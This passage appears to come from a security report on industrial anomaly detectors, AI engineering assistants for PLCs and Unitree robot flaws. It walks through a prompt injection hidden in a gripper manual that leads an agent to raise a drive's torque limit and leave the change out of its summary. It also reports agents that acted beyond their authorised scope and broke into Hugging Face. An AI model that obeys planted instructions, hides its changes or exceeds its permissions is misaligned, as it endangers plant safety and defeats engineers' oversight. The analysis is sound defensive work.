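Replay is the best method for an attacker who controls every signal, but it can backfire when the attacker controls only some. In one series of tests on BATADAL, replaying some of the signals made the detector flag more readings than before, until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails when the attacker controls less than 95% of the signals. This is too strong, because replaying one controller's signals cut recall on the same network from 60% to 36%. The search did far more damage on WADI, where forging four of the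 82 signals cut recall to 12%.

The team also ran the detector live on the testbed. It caught four of five manipulations when the attacker did not alter the readings, and none of the five when the attacker forged them. The autoencoder took about 5 milliseconds to produce each forgery, well within the 10 seconds between readings.

These are early detectors, but later work found that some others were even easier to mislead. Erba and Tippenhauer tested four detectors of other types published at leading security conferences, and three failed against simple forgeries. Even freezing a reading at a constant value could work, although a person looking at the chart would notice the flat line. The detectors had evidently not learned the plant's physics reliably. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) examines how model accuracy and the alarm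 threshold limit what an attacker can hide.

### "Baiting AI": delays instead of false readings

An attacker can also disturb a process without forging any values. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a testbed in which a Siemens controller mixes liquids from two tanks in a third. Their attack software slightly delays selected control messages, which wears out the valves and makes the mixture less accurate. It learned which messages to delay and when through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives a score for the results. The score rewarded disturbing the process and penalised being detected. The team trained the software in a simulation before trying it on the physical equipment.

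A cautious version of the attack put the process about 3% off its set points. A bolder version reached 9% but was generally easier to detect. Five neural networks watched for the attack using features of the network traffic, so the results do not carry over directly to detectors that reconstruct sensor readings. Against crude, random delays, these networks had a recall of 84% to 99%. Against the cautious attack, their recall depended on what the attacker knew:

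| Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Recall | Recall after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 70% | 68% to 71% |
| Partial | 28% to 37% | 43% to 50% |
| Full | 0.1% or less | 5% to 7% |

Adversarial training helped most against an attacker with partial knowledge. It barely changed recall against an attacker with no knowledge, but it reduced the share of false alarms from about half to about 40%. The best combination of defences still missed nearly half of the malicious activity on average across the attacks.

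It is harder for an attacker to get full knowledge of the detector in a plant than in a car, because a plant usually trains its detector on its own process. An intruder on the monitoring server could still copy the detector. Pasikhani and colleagues did not test detectors based on physical rules. They expect the attack to be harder in fast motion control, where even a delay of milliseconds may be noticeable.

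### Fourteen false alarms a day

Lowering the detection threshold can catch more attacks, but it also produces more false alarms. Erba and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged about 1% of normal readings on both of their datasets. At that rate, a detector that checks one reading a minute would raise about 14 false alarms a day, or more than 5,200 a year, in a plant that may face one attack a year or none.

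Let *r* be the detector's recall, *f* its false-alarm rate and *p* the share of all readings that belong to an attack. The probability that an alarm is real is then:

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose there is one attack in a year, it lasts an hour, and the detector flags 70% of the readings during it. Then *p* is 60 minutes out of 525,600, and the probability that an alarm is real is 0.8%, so more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

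This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because attacks make up so much of their data. In one processed version of SWaT, a widely used dataset from a water-treatment testbed, attacks make up 12.14% of the readings. With the same *r* and *f*, an alarm on that dataset has a 91% probability of being real. A buyer who sees only benchmark results will expect the detector to be far more useful than it will be in the plant.

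If an operator needs 10 minutes to check an alarm, 14 alarms a day take 2 hours and 20 minutes. After some weeks without a real attack, operators will probably start to acknowledge alarms without investigating, and may well do the same when an attack is real. Management can instead raise the threshold to reduce the number of alarms, but this lets attackers falsify readings by a larger amount without being detected. In the three-sensor example, raising θ from 0.001 to 0.004 doubles the error that a single forged reading can have without causing an alarm, from about 0.05 to 0.11.

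Waiting for several suspicious readings in a row before raising an alarm is a better remedy. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once every two years. In practice they are more common, because one unusual event, such as a pump test, affects many successive readings. Erba and colleagues' live detector averaged its errors over five minutes and still raised two 10-minute false alarms in seven quiet hours. At that rate, a plant would have about seven a day.

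### Drift and poisoning

False alarms also tend to increase as a detector gets older. Sensors age, pumps wear and demand changes with the seasons, so normal readings gradually move away from those in the training data, which engineers call drift. Kravchik and colleagues cite a comparison of two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed, in which drift made the old detector useless until it was retrained on new data.

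An attacker can also exploit retraining. Suppose the attacker in the three-sensor example wants to report a level of 0.20 when the true level is 0.50. Reporting 0.20 immediately would set off the alarm, but an error of 0.05 stays just below the threshold. If the detector retrains on the false readings and accepts them as normal, the attacker can add another 0.05. Reaching 0.20 takes six such steps, which means six weeks if the plant retrains weekly and six years if it retrains once a year. A real detector would adapt more slowly, since it would also learn from older, untampered data.

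The attacker's false readings must not raise an alarm during the preparation, and the planned attack must not raise one afterwards. The retrained detector must also still accept normal readings, because many false alarms would draw attention. Kravchik and colleagues wrote two algorithms that search for suitable false readings and report that both worked on synthetic and real plant data. They assumed that the attacker knows the detector's internals and retraining schedule, which they consider realistic for state-sponsored groups.

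The evidence on how easily poisoning succeeds is mixed. Earlier the same year, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found that an autoencoder trained on SWaT resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the dataset. That result covers only the poisoning methods tested, so it is a weak reason to trust automatic retraining.

Poisoning of this kind looks just like drift in the data. Deposits on a level sensor might make it read 0.05 too low one month and 0.10 too low the next, and an intruder can send exactly the same numbers. Even a better detector cannot tell the two apart from those numbers alone, so someone has to look for the cause outside the data. A technician can measure the tank by hand, clean and recalibrate the sensor, and compare its local display with the value that reaches the controller. If the display and the controller disagree, the fault or the attacker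 is probably somewhere between them.

### What contaminated training data does

Attack data can also get into a training set by accident. An engineer may export last month's readings without knowing that they include an intrusion, or mark the wrong hours when removing one. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 11 detectors. They used SWaT data with 449,919 records and 44 signals and trained each detector on normal records only.

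The researchers then contaminated the training data in three ways. They added randomly chosen attack records labeled as normal, added the attack records closest to the average normal state, or added random noise to normal records. The contamination amounted to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

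| Detector | What it looks at | F1, clean data | Attacks missed, clean data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction of 30 successive records | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of nearby training records | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to nearby training records | 0.87 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction of one record | 0.87 | 20% | 0.30 |
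| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training record | 0.85 | 23% | 0.65 |
| One-class SVM | A boundary around the normal data | 0.81 | 29% | 0.07 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Reconstruction by a linear model | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
| Histogram method | How common each signal's value is | 0.77 | 34% | 0.01 |
| Cluster-based method | Distance to groups of normal records | 0.75 | 39% | 0.18 |
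| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a record | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from the centre of the data | 0.73 | 32% | 0.13 |

The five detectors that scored highest on clean data also had the five largest drops in score. Randomly chosen attack records did the most damage overall. At 1%, they cut the LSTM autoencoder's score from 0.88 to 0.44 and the nearest-neighbour method's from 0.85 to 0.34. The ordinary autoencoder's score fell more gradually, to 0.57 at 10%. Attack records that resembled the average normal state were often less harmful in small amounts, but at 10% they badly affected several methods that rely on nearby records. Random noise made little difference, though the researchers tested only one noise level.

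Even slight contamination affects the nearest-neighbour method, which flags a record as suspicious if its fifth-closest training record is far away. Once a handful of records from an attack are in the training data, the same attack has close neighbours and looks normal. PCA and the histogram method summarise all the data, so a few bad records hardly change the summary.

The experiment probably exaggerates the loss for detectors that compare nearby records. Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, so readings taken moments apart during the same attack could end up in both the training and the test data. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), which introduces a new water-quality dataset, cites such leakage as a leading cause of irreproducible results in science that uses machine learning. The experiment is also too favourable to the detectors in one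 respect, because the researchers set every threshold with clean, labelled examples of attacks, which few plants have.

Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and the one-class SVM as a compromise between accuracy, robustness and computing requirements. This is reasonable for accidental contamination, at least on this one dataset. It is less convincing against a determined attacker, because Rubinstein and colleagues, whose earlier work they cite, distorted PCA detectors with deliberate poisoning. Contamination did not reduce the isolation forest's performance, but that detector already missed 42% of attack records without it.

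### Which defences hold

Vetting the training data is the most direct defence against contamination. Engineers select periods when maintenance logs, laboratory samples and meter totals agree with the sensor record, and exclude data from just before and after known incidents. This removes many accidental errors but can miss an intrusion that nobody has noticed. To catch gradual poisoning, the plant should also keep the original detector and check new data against it. In the tank example, the total shift of 0.30 is obvious when compared with the original readings, even though each step of 0.05 looks harmless compared with the previous week's. Ordinary drift will also show up in this check, so the plant needs technicians with time to inspect the sensors.

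The detector's vendor can build such a comparison into the product, but usually can't judge whether a customer's training data is clean, because the logs and the people who remember the incidents are at the plant.

Physical rules have the advantage that they do not change when the model is retrained. If a tank has an area of 20 m² and takes in 20 m³ an hour more than it releases, its level rises by one metre an hour. A program running alongside the model can check this and raise an alarm if the reported level falls, even if the model has learned to accept such readings. The rule needs some tolerance for leaks and measurement errors, and an attacker who controls the inflow, outflow and level sensors can satisfy it. Engineers should derive such rules from the plant's design, because rules that software extracts from past data are less dependable. One of the three detectors that Erba and Tippenhauer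 misled used rules extracted from data. Pasikhani and colleagues suggest simple limits in the controller, for instance on how long a process may take to respond to a command.

Independent sensors make it harder to forge a consistent set of readings. A second sensor of the same type beside the first helps if one breaks down, but as Kravchik and colleagues point out, an attacker can probably reach both, and they often share a supply chain. A pressure gauge at the bottom of a tank, with its own cable to a separate controller, is a better check on an ultrasonic level sensor at the top. A float switch that cuts off the pump directly would prevent an overflow even if every digital reading were false.

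Authenticating the sensor signals would stop an attacker from altering them on the network, though Erba and colleagues note that it burdens normal operation. Authentication does not help if someone tampers with the sensor itself or with what it measures. In *Adapting Noise-Driven PUF and AI for Secure WBG ICS*, Kelly and Chamon (2025) propose identifying devices by the electrical noise of their power electronics, but they have tested this only in simulation.

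Under change control, a plant treats a retrained detector like a change to the controller's program. Someone requests the new version, tests it on stored examples of attacks and keeps the old one as a fallback. A process engineer and a security specialist then approve it. The tests would expose the kind of damage that Ozbek and colleagues measured, provided that intruders can't alter the stored examples. They may not expose poisoning that makes the detector miss one particular attack but otherwise behave normally.

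Approving a retrained model also takes time, and drift continues and false alarms accumulate while the plant waits. Retraining every night avoids this delay, but no engineer can review a new model every night. Retraining a few times a year, with an extra round after major maintenance, is probably a better compromise for most plants. It gives a patient attacker fewer opportunities to shift the model gradually, and it gives technicians a chance to recalibrate the sensors before the model learns from their readings.

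## Engineering assistants that write controller code

An engineering assistant helps write the program that controls a process, whereas an anomaly detector only watches the process. The assistant is a language model connected to the software engineers use to program PLCs, configure motors and design operator screens. Its mistakes reach the machine when an engineer loads the finished program into the controller.

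### The products in late 2026

Siemens made its assistants for TIA Portal, its engineering software for factory automation, more autonomous within two years. In February 2025, the Engineering Copilot, part of the Industrial Copilot family, was a chatbot. According to Devicebase, it connected an engineer's copy of TIA Portal to the customer's own account with Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft cloud service for language models. A later version could carry out tasks by itself, and users could switch each capability on or off.

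In April 2026, Siemens launched the Eigen Engineering Agent, which plans a task, carries it out in the project and revises the result until it meets set criteria. Siemens (2026) called this a move "from assistance to autonomous execution". In November, Siemens announced a version for PCS 7, its control system for chemical and pharmaceutical plants.

| Product | What it may read | What it may change |
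|---|---|---|
| Engineering Copilot, early 2025 | Typed questions and requests | Drafts code that the engineer can bring into the project |
| Eigen for TIA Portal | Program blocks, operator screens, device lists, electrical design files, uploaded documents | PLC code, operator screens, drive settings, devices, network configuration |
| Eigen for PCS 7 | Control charts, project settings, lists of sensors, valves and pumps | Prepares charts and control modules, including alarm limits, for engineers to review and apply |

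The TIA Portal version has broad permissions. Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, a blog post by an automation engineer, lists deleting devices among the agent's functions. Rockwell Automation, a US competitor, offers a copilot in FactoryTalk Design Studio, its cloud-based engineering software. The copilot can explain a project's code and draft new code from a typed request.

TIA Portal V21.1, which Siemens scheduled for release at the end of November 2026, makes projects easier for such tools to read. According to CAD NEWS's *Kontinuierlicher Zugriff auf neue Software*, its Simatic Source Documents store engineering data as plain text and now also cover the hardware configuration. Engineers can keep these files in Git, a version-control system, and compare versions line by line, and AI systems can process them too. The format also covers the safety variants of the programming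 languages, according to Antomatix, which engineers use for functional safety. A plant that gives an AI tool write access to a whole exported project may therefore also be letting it change the safety program.

### How a hidden instruction reaches the controller

Suppose an engineer wants to add a lift with a gripper to a packaging line. The engineer uploads the gripper's manual as a PDF and asks the agent to write the program and set up the drive. If an attacker has tampered with the manual, a prompt injection can take this path:

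1. The attacker puts an instruction into a document that engineers are likely to use, such as a manual on a download site. Comments in a supplier's code library or device names in a spreadsheet would also work.
2. The engineer uploads the file, or the agent comes across it while searching the project.
3. The software converts the file to plain text. White or tiny letters that the engineer could not see are now ordinary text.
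4. The model receives this text together with the engineer's request and follows the hidden line.
5. The agent uses one of its tools to make the change, for instance to raise the torque limit of the drive.
6. The engineer receives a long list of changes and a summary. The same model wrote the summary, which may leave out the extra change.
7. The engineer approves everything and loads it into the controller.

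The plant and the vendor can both interrupt this path. Downloading manuals only from the manufacturer and checking their digital signatures makes the first step harder, but doesn't help if the attacker has broken into the manufacturer. At the third step, the software can turn each page into an image and read the text back from it, so the model receives only what a person could see. This removes invisible text, but not a visible sentence deep in a long manual that nobody reads.

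A stronger measure is to separate reading from acting. One model, without any tools, reads the manual and fills in a fixed form with the gripper's closing time, maximum force and supply voltage. The engineer checks these numbers against the manual, and only the numbers go to the agent that writes the program. An attacker could still try to get a false number into the form, but couldn't use it to send the agent written instructions, because it has no field for text. However, someone must design a form for each kind of document, and the agent doesn't receive any useful information that the form omits.

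Permissions limit the damage at the fifth step. An agent that writes a gripper program does not need to change torque limits, so its account should not let it. At the sixth step, the list of changes should come from the engineering software instead of the model. TIA Portal V21 already logs every project change with a time and a user name, according to *5 reasons to upgrade to TIA Portal V21*, a blog post by the distributor EandM. The log is far more useful if the agent has its own user name, because otherwise nobody can tell its changes from the engineer's.

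### What leaves the plant

Eigen connects the engineer's computer to a Siemens cloud service, so the request and some of the project data leave the site. A project can contain network addresses, alarm limits, product recipes and interlocks (the conditions that must hold before a machine may move). Competitors would be interested in the recipes. An intruder could use the rest to plan an attack, including how to make false readings consistent enough to mislead an anomaly detector.

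Siemens promises users of the PCS 7 version that they keep ownership of their data. But ownership doesn't determine who can read the data, how long the provider stores it or whether anyone trains a model on it. Customers need the contract to cover those points. They can also replace recipes and names with placeholders, or give the agent only the blocks it needs. Both measures make the agent's answers worse, since Eigen's main advantage over a general chatbot is its access to the whole project.

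A prompt injection can also leak project data. If the agent can open web addresses, an attacker may hide an instruction for it to send the data to an address they control. A firewall that lets the engineering computer reach only the vendor's service blocks the most direct route.

### How often the code is wrong

Even if nobody has tampered with the manual, the program may not work. Two benchmarks from October 2026 measure how often language models write faulty programs in Structured Text, a text-based PLC language. The simpler one tests single program blocks, and the other tests whether a program can run a simulated machine.

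In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 301 tasks, each with a hidden reference program. They ran each generated program and its reference on the same inputs and compared the outputs after every scan (one pass of the PLC through its cycle). Across eight models and four ways of using them, 84% of the programs compiled and 72% behaved correctly, so about one in seven that compiled was wrong.

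Longer tasks were much harder. The table shows the results when the models wrote the code directly, without automatic repairs. The last column is derived from the two before it.

| Length of the reference program | Compiled | Behaved correctly | Wrong programs among those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 lines | 91% | 87% | 4% |
| 21 to 40 lines | 89% | 80% | 9% |
| 41 to 80 lines | 73% | 55% | 25% |
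| More than 80 lines | 73% | 49% | 33% |

In one example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a program for a shift register, a row of four bits that all move one place when a pulse arrives. A plant might use one to remember which bottles on a conveyor are faulty. The program copied the new bit into the first place and then copied each place into the next in turn, so the new bit filled the whole register. When the register held 1111 and a 0 arrived, the result was 0000 instead of 0111, and three faulty bottles would have lost their marks. Two scans later, a reset cleared both this register and the correct one, and their outputs matched again.

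Such brief errors are easy to miss in testing. When Chen and colleagues tested 157 faulty programs, comparing only the last scan of each test missed 98 of them, and checking every fifth scan missed 34.

The benchmark is strict enough to count some rounding differences as failures. But more than half of the tasks came from public code collections that the models could have seen in training, which may make the benchmark easier. Most of the tasks are also short.

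Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, tested whether controller programs written by AI models complete their tasks. They connected each program to a simulated plant in which motors take time to move and workpieces can be left behind. The simulator sent the program new sensor readings after every scan. The 100 tasks were based on patterns in real industrial projects, and varying their conditions, for example by using a slower gripper, produced 473 cases. Each of six models wrote three programs for every task.

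GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, completed 84% of the easy cases, which involve a single function, and the same share of the medium cases, where several functions of one job depend on each other. It completed only 24.5% of the hard cases, where independent jobs share equipment. The next table shows results for the hard cases. A safety violation in the table is a breach of a stated rule, such as moving without an interlock.

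| Model | Motion control: completed | Motion control: safety violation | Material handling: completed | Material handling: safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 65.1% | 27.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.8% | 63.0% | 22.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.9% | 75.0% | 17.2% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 72.5% | 4.4% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.0% | 50.0% | 1.6% | 61.7% |
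| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 57.1% |

The violation rates count only programs that ran, and a program that hardly moves anything will break few rules. GPT-4o's relatively low rate in motion control therefore doesn't show that its code was good, because it completed none of those cases.

Kim and colleagues also looked at programs that had passed a basic check of their format and their inputs and outputs. Among the cases that passed, 37% for GPT-5.5 and 31% for Gemini 3.8 Flash still ended in failure or a safety violation. But fewer of Gemini 3.8 Flash's programs passed the check, so it completed about 57% of all cases without a violation, compared with about 62% for GPT-5.5.

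### Can the assistant check its own work?

Siemens says that Eigen validates all its outputs before an engineer sees them. The evidence on such self-checking is mixed. Chen and colleagues had a model write several versions of each program, repair the ones that did not compile, and choose among them using tests it wrote separately. This raised the share of correct programs from 75% to 83%. Kim and colleagues tried four published methods that combine code generation with checks and found no consistent improvement in the simulated plant.

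In one failure, a method called Agents4PLC generated both a program to hand a workpiece to a receiver and a list of properties that the program had to satisfy. The program passed the check against those properties but never released the workpiece. Because of the same error about how the sensor worked, both the program and the properties required the receiver to confirm receipt before the release, although the receiver could confirm only afterwards.

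Neither benchmark tested Eigen, which may do better because it can read the whole project. Siemens claims Eigen works two to five times as fast as a person, with up to 80% higher "solution quality", but the launch announcement doesn't define the term. According to Antomatix, Siemens states that it cannot guarantee correct PLC code and that engineers must check the results.

Both studies concern correct behaviour, but a program that behaves correctly can still be insecure. For example, it might accept any set point that arrives over the network, including one far above the machine's limit. A plant that uses generated code should test for such flaws separately, by sending the program values that no legitimate operator would enter.

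### Review, simulation and download

A human reviewer then checks the generated code for the gripper. Kim and colleagues give an example of an error that is easy to overlook. The program closes the gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. The commands are in the right order, and the program will usually work, but if the gripper is slow, the lift goes up without the workpiece. The reviewer has to notice that the program should wait for a sensor to confirm the grip instead of a fixed time.

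Simulation can expose this error, but only if someone tests a slow gripper. Engineers should vary the response times, starting positions and order of events across the range that the machine's specification allows. They must also record the whole run, since the final state can look correct even after a dangerous movement. Even a good simulation leaves things out. Kim and colleagues' simulator does not model contact forces or deformation, so it would not detect a gripper crushing the box.

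The last step is the download to the PLC. For the PCS 7 version, Siemens keeps the agent in the engineering environment, separate from the running plant, and engineers decide what moves into production. This arrangement is sound if the agent's account has no download rights and the agent cannot use the engineer's. The plant should also keep the previous program ready and make the first run at low speed with nobody near the machine. An independent safety system can still stop the lift if the new program fails.

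### Layers of defence and the tired reviewer

Michael Metzler, a vice president for cybersecurity in Siemens' Digital Industries division, argues for combining security measures in Help Net Security's *How AI agents reshape industrial automation and risk management* (2025). Siemens' approach, which it calls defence in depth and bases on IEC 62443, includes locks and guards at the site, protected networks and control systems, and identity checks on every communicating device. Metzler thinks AI agents fit into this approach without weakening it.

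He describes a central program, the orchestrator, that switches agents on and off as a task requires, based on what each can do. Users choose which agents may run. He recommends extensive testing of prompts and responses before shipment, and Siemens also runs penetration tests on its assistants. He advises plant managers to begin with non-critical processes and says people should keep oversight throughout.

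This is sensible advice, and much of it would help in the gripper example. However, the interviewer also asked what would happen if an attacker took over an agent in a power plant or on a production line, and Metzler described safeguards but not the consequences. His case also depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose the reviewer and the simulation each miss one unsafe program in five. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss one in 25. If the simulation uses tests that the agent wrote, and the reviewer relies on the agent's explanation, the same misunderstanding can get past both, and both may miss close to one in five.

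The opposing worry is that reviewers will approve code without checking it. Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* presents it as a benefit that engineers review output "rather than building from scratch". Someone who writes a program has to think about every line, but a reviewer can skim a neat program with good comments. There is also more code to review. If an agent delivers 100 program blocks a month and one in seven is wrong, as in Chen and colleagues' results, the reviewer faces about 14 faulty blocks. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of them misses one or two, while one who has grown used to good drafts and catches half misses seven.

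Siemens reports that new engineers at a builder of car production lines learned a project in days instead of weeks because they could ask the agent about it. Some of these engineers may then have to judge the agent's changes to a machine they know mainly from the agent's answers.

Engineers who type thousands of alarm limits from a spreadsheet into a control system also get tired and make mistakes. The PCS 7 agent may well be better for this task because it compares the result with the original list and, when the list changes, proposes changes only where the data differs. An engineer can check a short list of differences properly. The worry is more serious for new control logic, which has no original to compare it with.

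Before seeing the assistant's draft, a reviewer can write down the conditions a safe program must meet, then test the draft against them. A manager can occasionally insert a known fault into a draft, on a copy of the project, and track the share of these faults that reviewers find. If the share falls, the plant needs smaller changes or more reviewers. These precautions take time and reduce the savings that justified the assistant.

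### Suggestions, approvals and autonomous actions

How much damage a mistake or prompt injection can do depends largely on whether the assistant only makes suggestions, acts after approval, or acts on its own.

| Level | Example | Result of a successful injection | Most important safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | The assistant displays code, and the engineer copies it into the project | Bad advice on the screen | The engineer's own knowledge |
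| Action after approval | The agent prepares 40 new alarm limits, and the engineer applies them | A bad change, if the engineer approves it | An exact list of changes from the engineering software |
| Autonomous action | The agent edits blocks and adds devices until its tests pass | A bad change before anyone has looked | Narrow permissions and a separate copy of the project |

A suggestion is the safest of these, but it gives little protection to an engineer who pastes in code without reading it. Approval works best for small changes with visible consequences. Autonomous action can be acceptable in a copy of the project that isn't connected to the plant, because the engineer can discard the copy. Autonomous action on a running controller would be reckless for most machines. CISA and its partners also say that language models should not make safety decisions.

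Siemens' descriptions can make it hard for a buyer to tell which level applies. Plant Automation Technology's *Siemens introduces AI agents for industrial automation* (2025) carried Siemens' announcement of agents that execute entire processes "without human intervention". Two weeks later, Metzler said that agents should augment people and not replace their oversight. The statements are compatible if the agent edits the project on its own and a person decides what reaches the machine. A buyer should still ask for a list of actions that need approval, and find out whether one click can approve several at once.

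Antomatix's test of Eigen shows how an engineer might move from one level to the next. The engineer hid a fault in a conveyor program, so that the motor would start only if the start and stop signals were both on. The agent was told to find the cause without changing anything, and was to receive permission to edit the program only after the diagnosis. This is a good order of work, but telling the model not to change anything doesn't prevent it from doing so, whereas a read-only account would.

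In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents had acted outside their authorised scope during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the company Hugging Face. A plant should therefore enforce an agent's limits outside the model, through user accounts, firewalls and passwords that the agent never receives. Devicebase lists user roles and central access management among TIA Portal's functions, so customers already have some of the tools for this.

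Permissions become harder to manage when agents work together. Siemens plans to connect its agents with those of other companies. One agent's output then becomes another's input, so a hidden instruction in a manual could pass from an agent with read-only access to one with edit access. The orchestrator should give each agent only the rights its task needs, and the receiving agent should treat messages from other agents with the same caution as an uploaded PDF.

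## Unitree robots: ordinary software flaws in an AI product

Unitree Robotics, a Chinese manufacturer, sells four-legged robots such as the Go2 and B2 and humanoids such as the G1 and H1. The G1 has trained vision models and an AI chatbot. Researchers took over Unitree's robots through flaws that could occur in any connected device. They did not attack a model, unlike the attackers in the previous cases, who attacked models through their inputs, training data or the text they read.

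Unitree is a frequent target partly because its robots are available and affordable, as the robot-security researcher Víctor Mayoral-Vilches explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (April 2025) reported that two researchers had found that the Go1 robot dog, an older model, had an apparent backdoor that let outsiders spy on customers around the world.

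### One key for every robot

The same two researchers described a more serious problem that September. Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis*, call their attack UniPwn. It concerns the way an owner connects a new robot to Wi-Fi. The owner's phone sends the network name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link, and three mistakes in this setup together gave an attacker full control:

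- **Shared key.** The robot encrypted the Bluetooth messages, but every robot had the same key, so anyone who extracted it from one could talk to all the others.
- **Weak login.** The robot trusted any sender who could encrypt one fixed word with that key.
- **Command injection.** The robot inserted the network name and password into a system command without checking them. It ran the command as root, the account with unlimited rights, so an attacker could put commands of their own in those fields.

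Command injection resembles prompt injection, but a programmer can repair it completely by passing the text to the system strictly as data.

The flaws affected the Go2, B2, G1 and H1. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) also lists the R1, a newer humanoid. An attacker had to be within Bluetooth range but didn't need to touch the robot or know its owner's password.

### Disclosure and fixes

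| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 April 2025 | Makris finds the command injection |
| 14 May 2025 | Finisterre contacts Unitree |
| Late May 2025 | Unitree creates an email address for security reports |
| July 2025 | Makris publishes the shared key; Unitree says fixes may take "quarters or years" |
| 20 September 2025 | Makris and Finisterre publish UniPwn |
| 29 September 2025 | Unitree says it has completed most of the fixes and will release them soon |
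| February 2026 | Researchers disclose two more flaws in the Go2 and a weakness in firmware updates |
| July 2026 | Unitree closes a hole in its cloud service |
| 27 August 2026 | Olivier Laflamme publishes two ways to take over the G1 EDU, a separate version of the G1 |
| 1 September 2026 | Unitree releases firmware 1.5.5.0 for the G1 EDU |

The account of events in 2025 comes mainly from the researchers, who were angry by the end. Finisterre sent the report to sales, marketing and personnel addresses, and Unitree had no security address until two weeks later. The company refused both an in-person demonstration and the loan of a robot. Siemens, by comparison, has a standing team, ProductCERT, to handle such reports.

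The researchers can also be criticized for publishing the key in July, before any fix, because this saved attackers the work of extracting it. But owners could not protect themselves against a flaw they did not know about, and Unitree had given no date for a repair.

INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists firmware up to 1.4.4 for the G1 and H1, and up to 1.1.8 for the Go2 and B2, as vulnerable to UniPwn. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes other flaws in the Go2. Version 1.1.7 would run code from messages that carried no login. In version 1.1.11, Laflamme could get his code onto the robot by tampering with the phone app's database of preprogrammed actions.

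Laflamme's August findings on the G1 EDU begin with firmware 1.4.5, according to the Russian magazine Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). By then, Bluetooth setup required a key specific to the robot, a clear improvement. But Unitree's cloud service would give that key to any customers who asked, without checking that they owned the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). With the key, Laflamme could exploit another programming error in the Wi-Fi setup and again gain root access.

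His other attack used the chatbot. The robot let users upload documents for the chatbot to draw on, but did not restrict where it stored them. An attacker on the local network could therefore place a program in a folder that another service trusted. This is an old kind of error in handling file names, although it occurred in an AI function. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) also lists a fixed key that every account on the robot could read.

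Unitree handled these reports much better. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) notes that the company fixed the cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics, 2026) reports that version 1.5.5.0 of the robots' own software blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked this himself. Owners should install the update and still keep the robot on an isolated network.

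### What the G1 sends out

Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the company Alias Robotics, took a Unitree G1 robot apart and examined its software and network traffic for *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025). He found that the robot connected to two servers in China within seconds of starting. Every five minutes it reported its battery voltages, body tilt, joint positions, motor temperatures, running programs and memory use. He found no notice to the user, request for consent or way to opt out.

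The study goes further and calls the robot a "trojan horse" for espionage. The robot has the equipment for it, including a depth camera, two microphones and a laser scanner, and its software passes their data around internally. But in the shorter paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that they could not confirm from their limited inspection that the robot sent sound or pictures to China.

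The traffic measured in the study also appears too small for continuous audio or video, at least over these two connections. In ten minutes, the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to the other, about 215 kilobytes in total. Speech compressed to 16 kilobits a second would take 1.2 megabytes in that time, and video far more. The study also reports a rate of 1.03 megabits a second for the main server, but that would add up to about 77 megabytes in ten minutes, so the figure may describe short bursts. The robot could still have sent recordings at other times or over the chatbot's separate connection.

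A competitor could learn from the reports, even without sound or pictures, when a factory uses its robots and how hard they work. Mayoral-Vilches argues that sending the reports without consent breaches European data protection law. That depends partly on whether the data relates to a person, which is easier to argue for a voice recording than for a motor temperature.

### Whom the firmware protection protects

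The G1 encrypts its configuration files in two layers. The outer layer uses the same key in every G1, and Mayoral-Vilches recovered that key in less than 0.02 seconds. The inner layer depends on each robot's hardware identifiers, and he could not break it in more than 500 attempts. He rates the robot's overall security B+ and considers it probably the most elaborate of any commercial robot so far.

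That grade is hard to reconcile with his other findings. His comparison table lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets, although he had just extracted one. The robot stored a private key for Unitree's servers in a file that any program could read, and it did not verify the server's identity on one of its connections. It also used a version of ROS 2, a common software framework for robots, that had been unsupported since May 2023. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product, would have made the outdated version easy to spot.

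The encryption also prevents customers from changing the server addresses, which are in the encrypted files, and the robot restarts the reporting programs if someone stops them. The practical remedy is to block the traffic with a firewall or to isolate the robot completely, which disables some of its functions.

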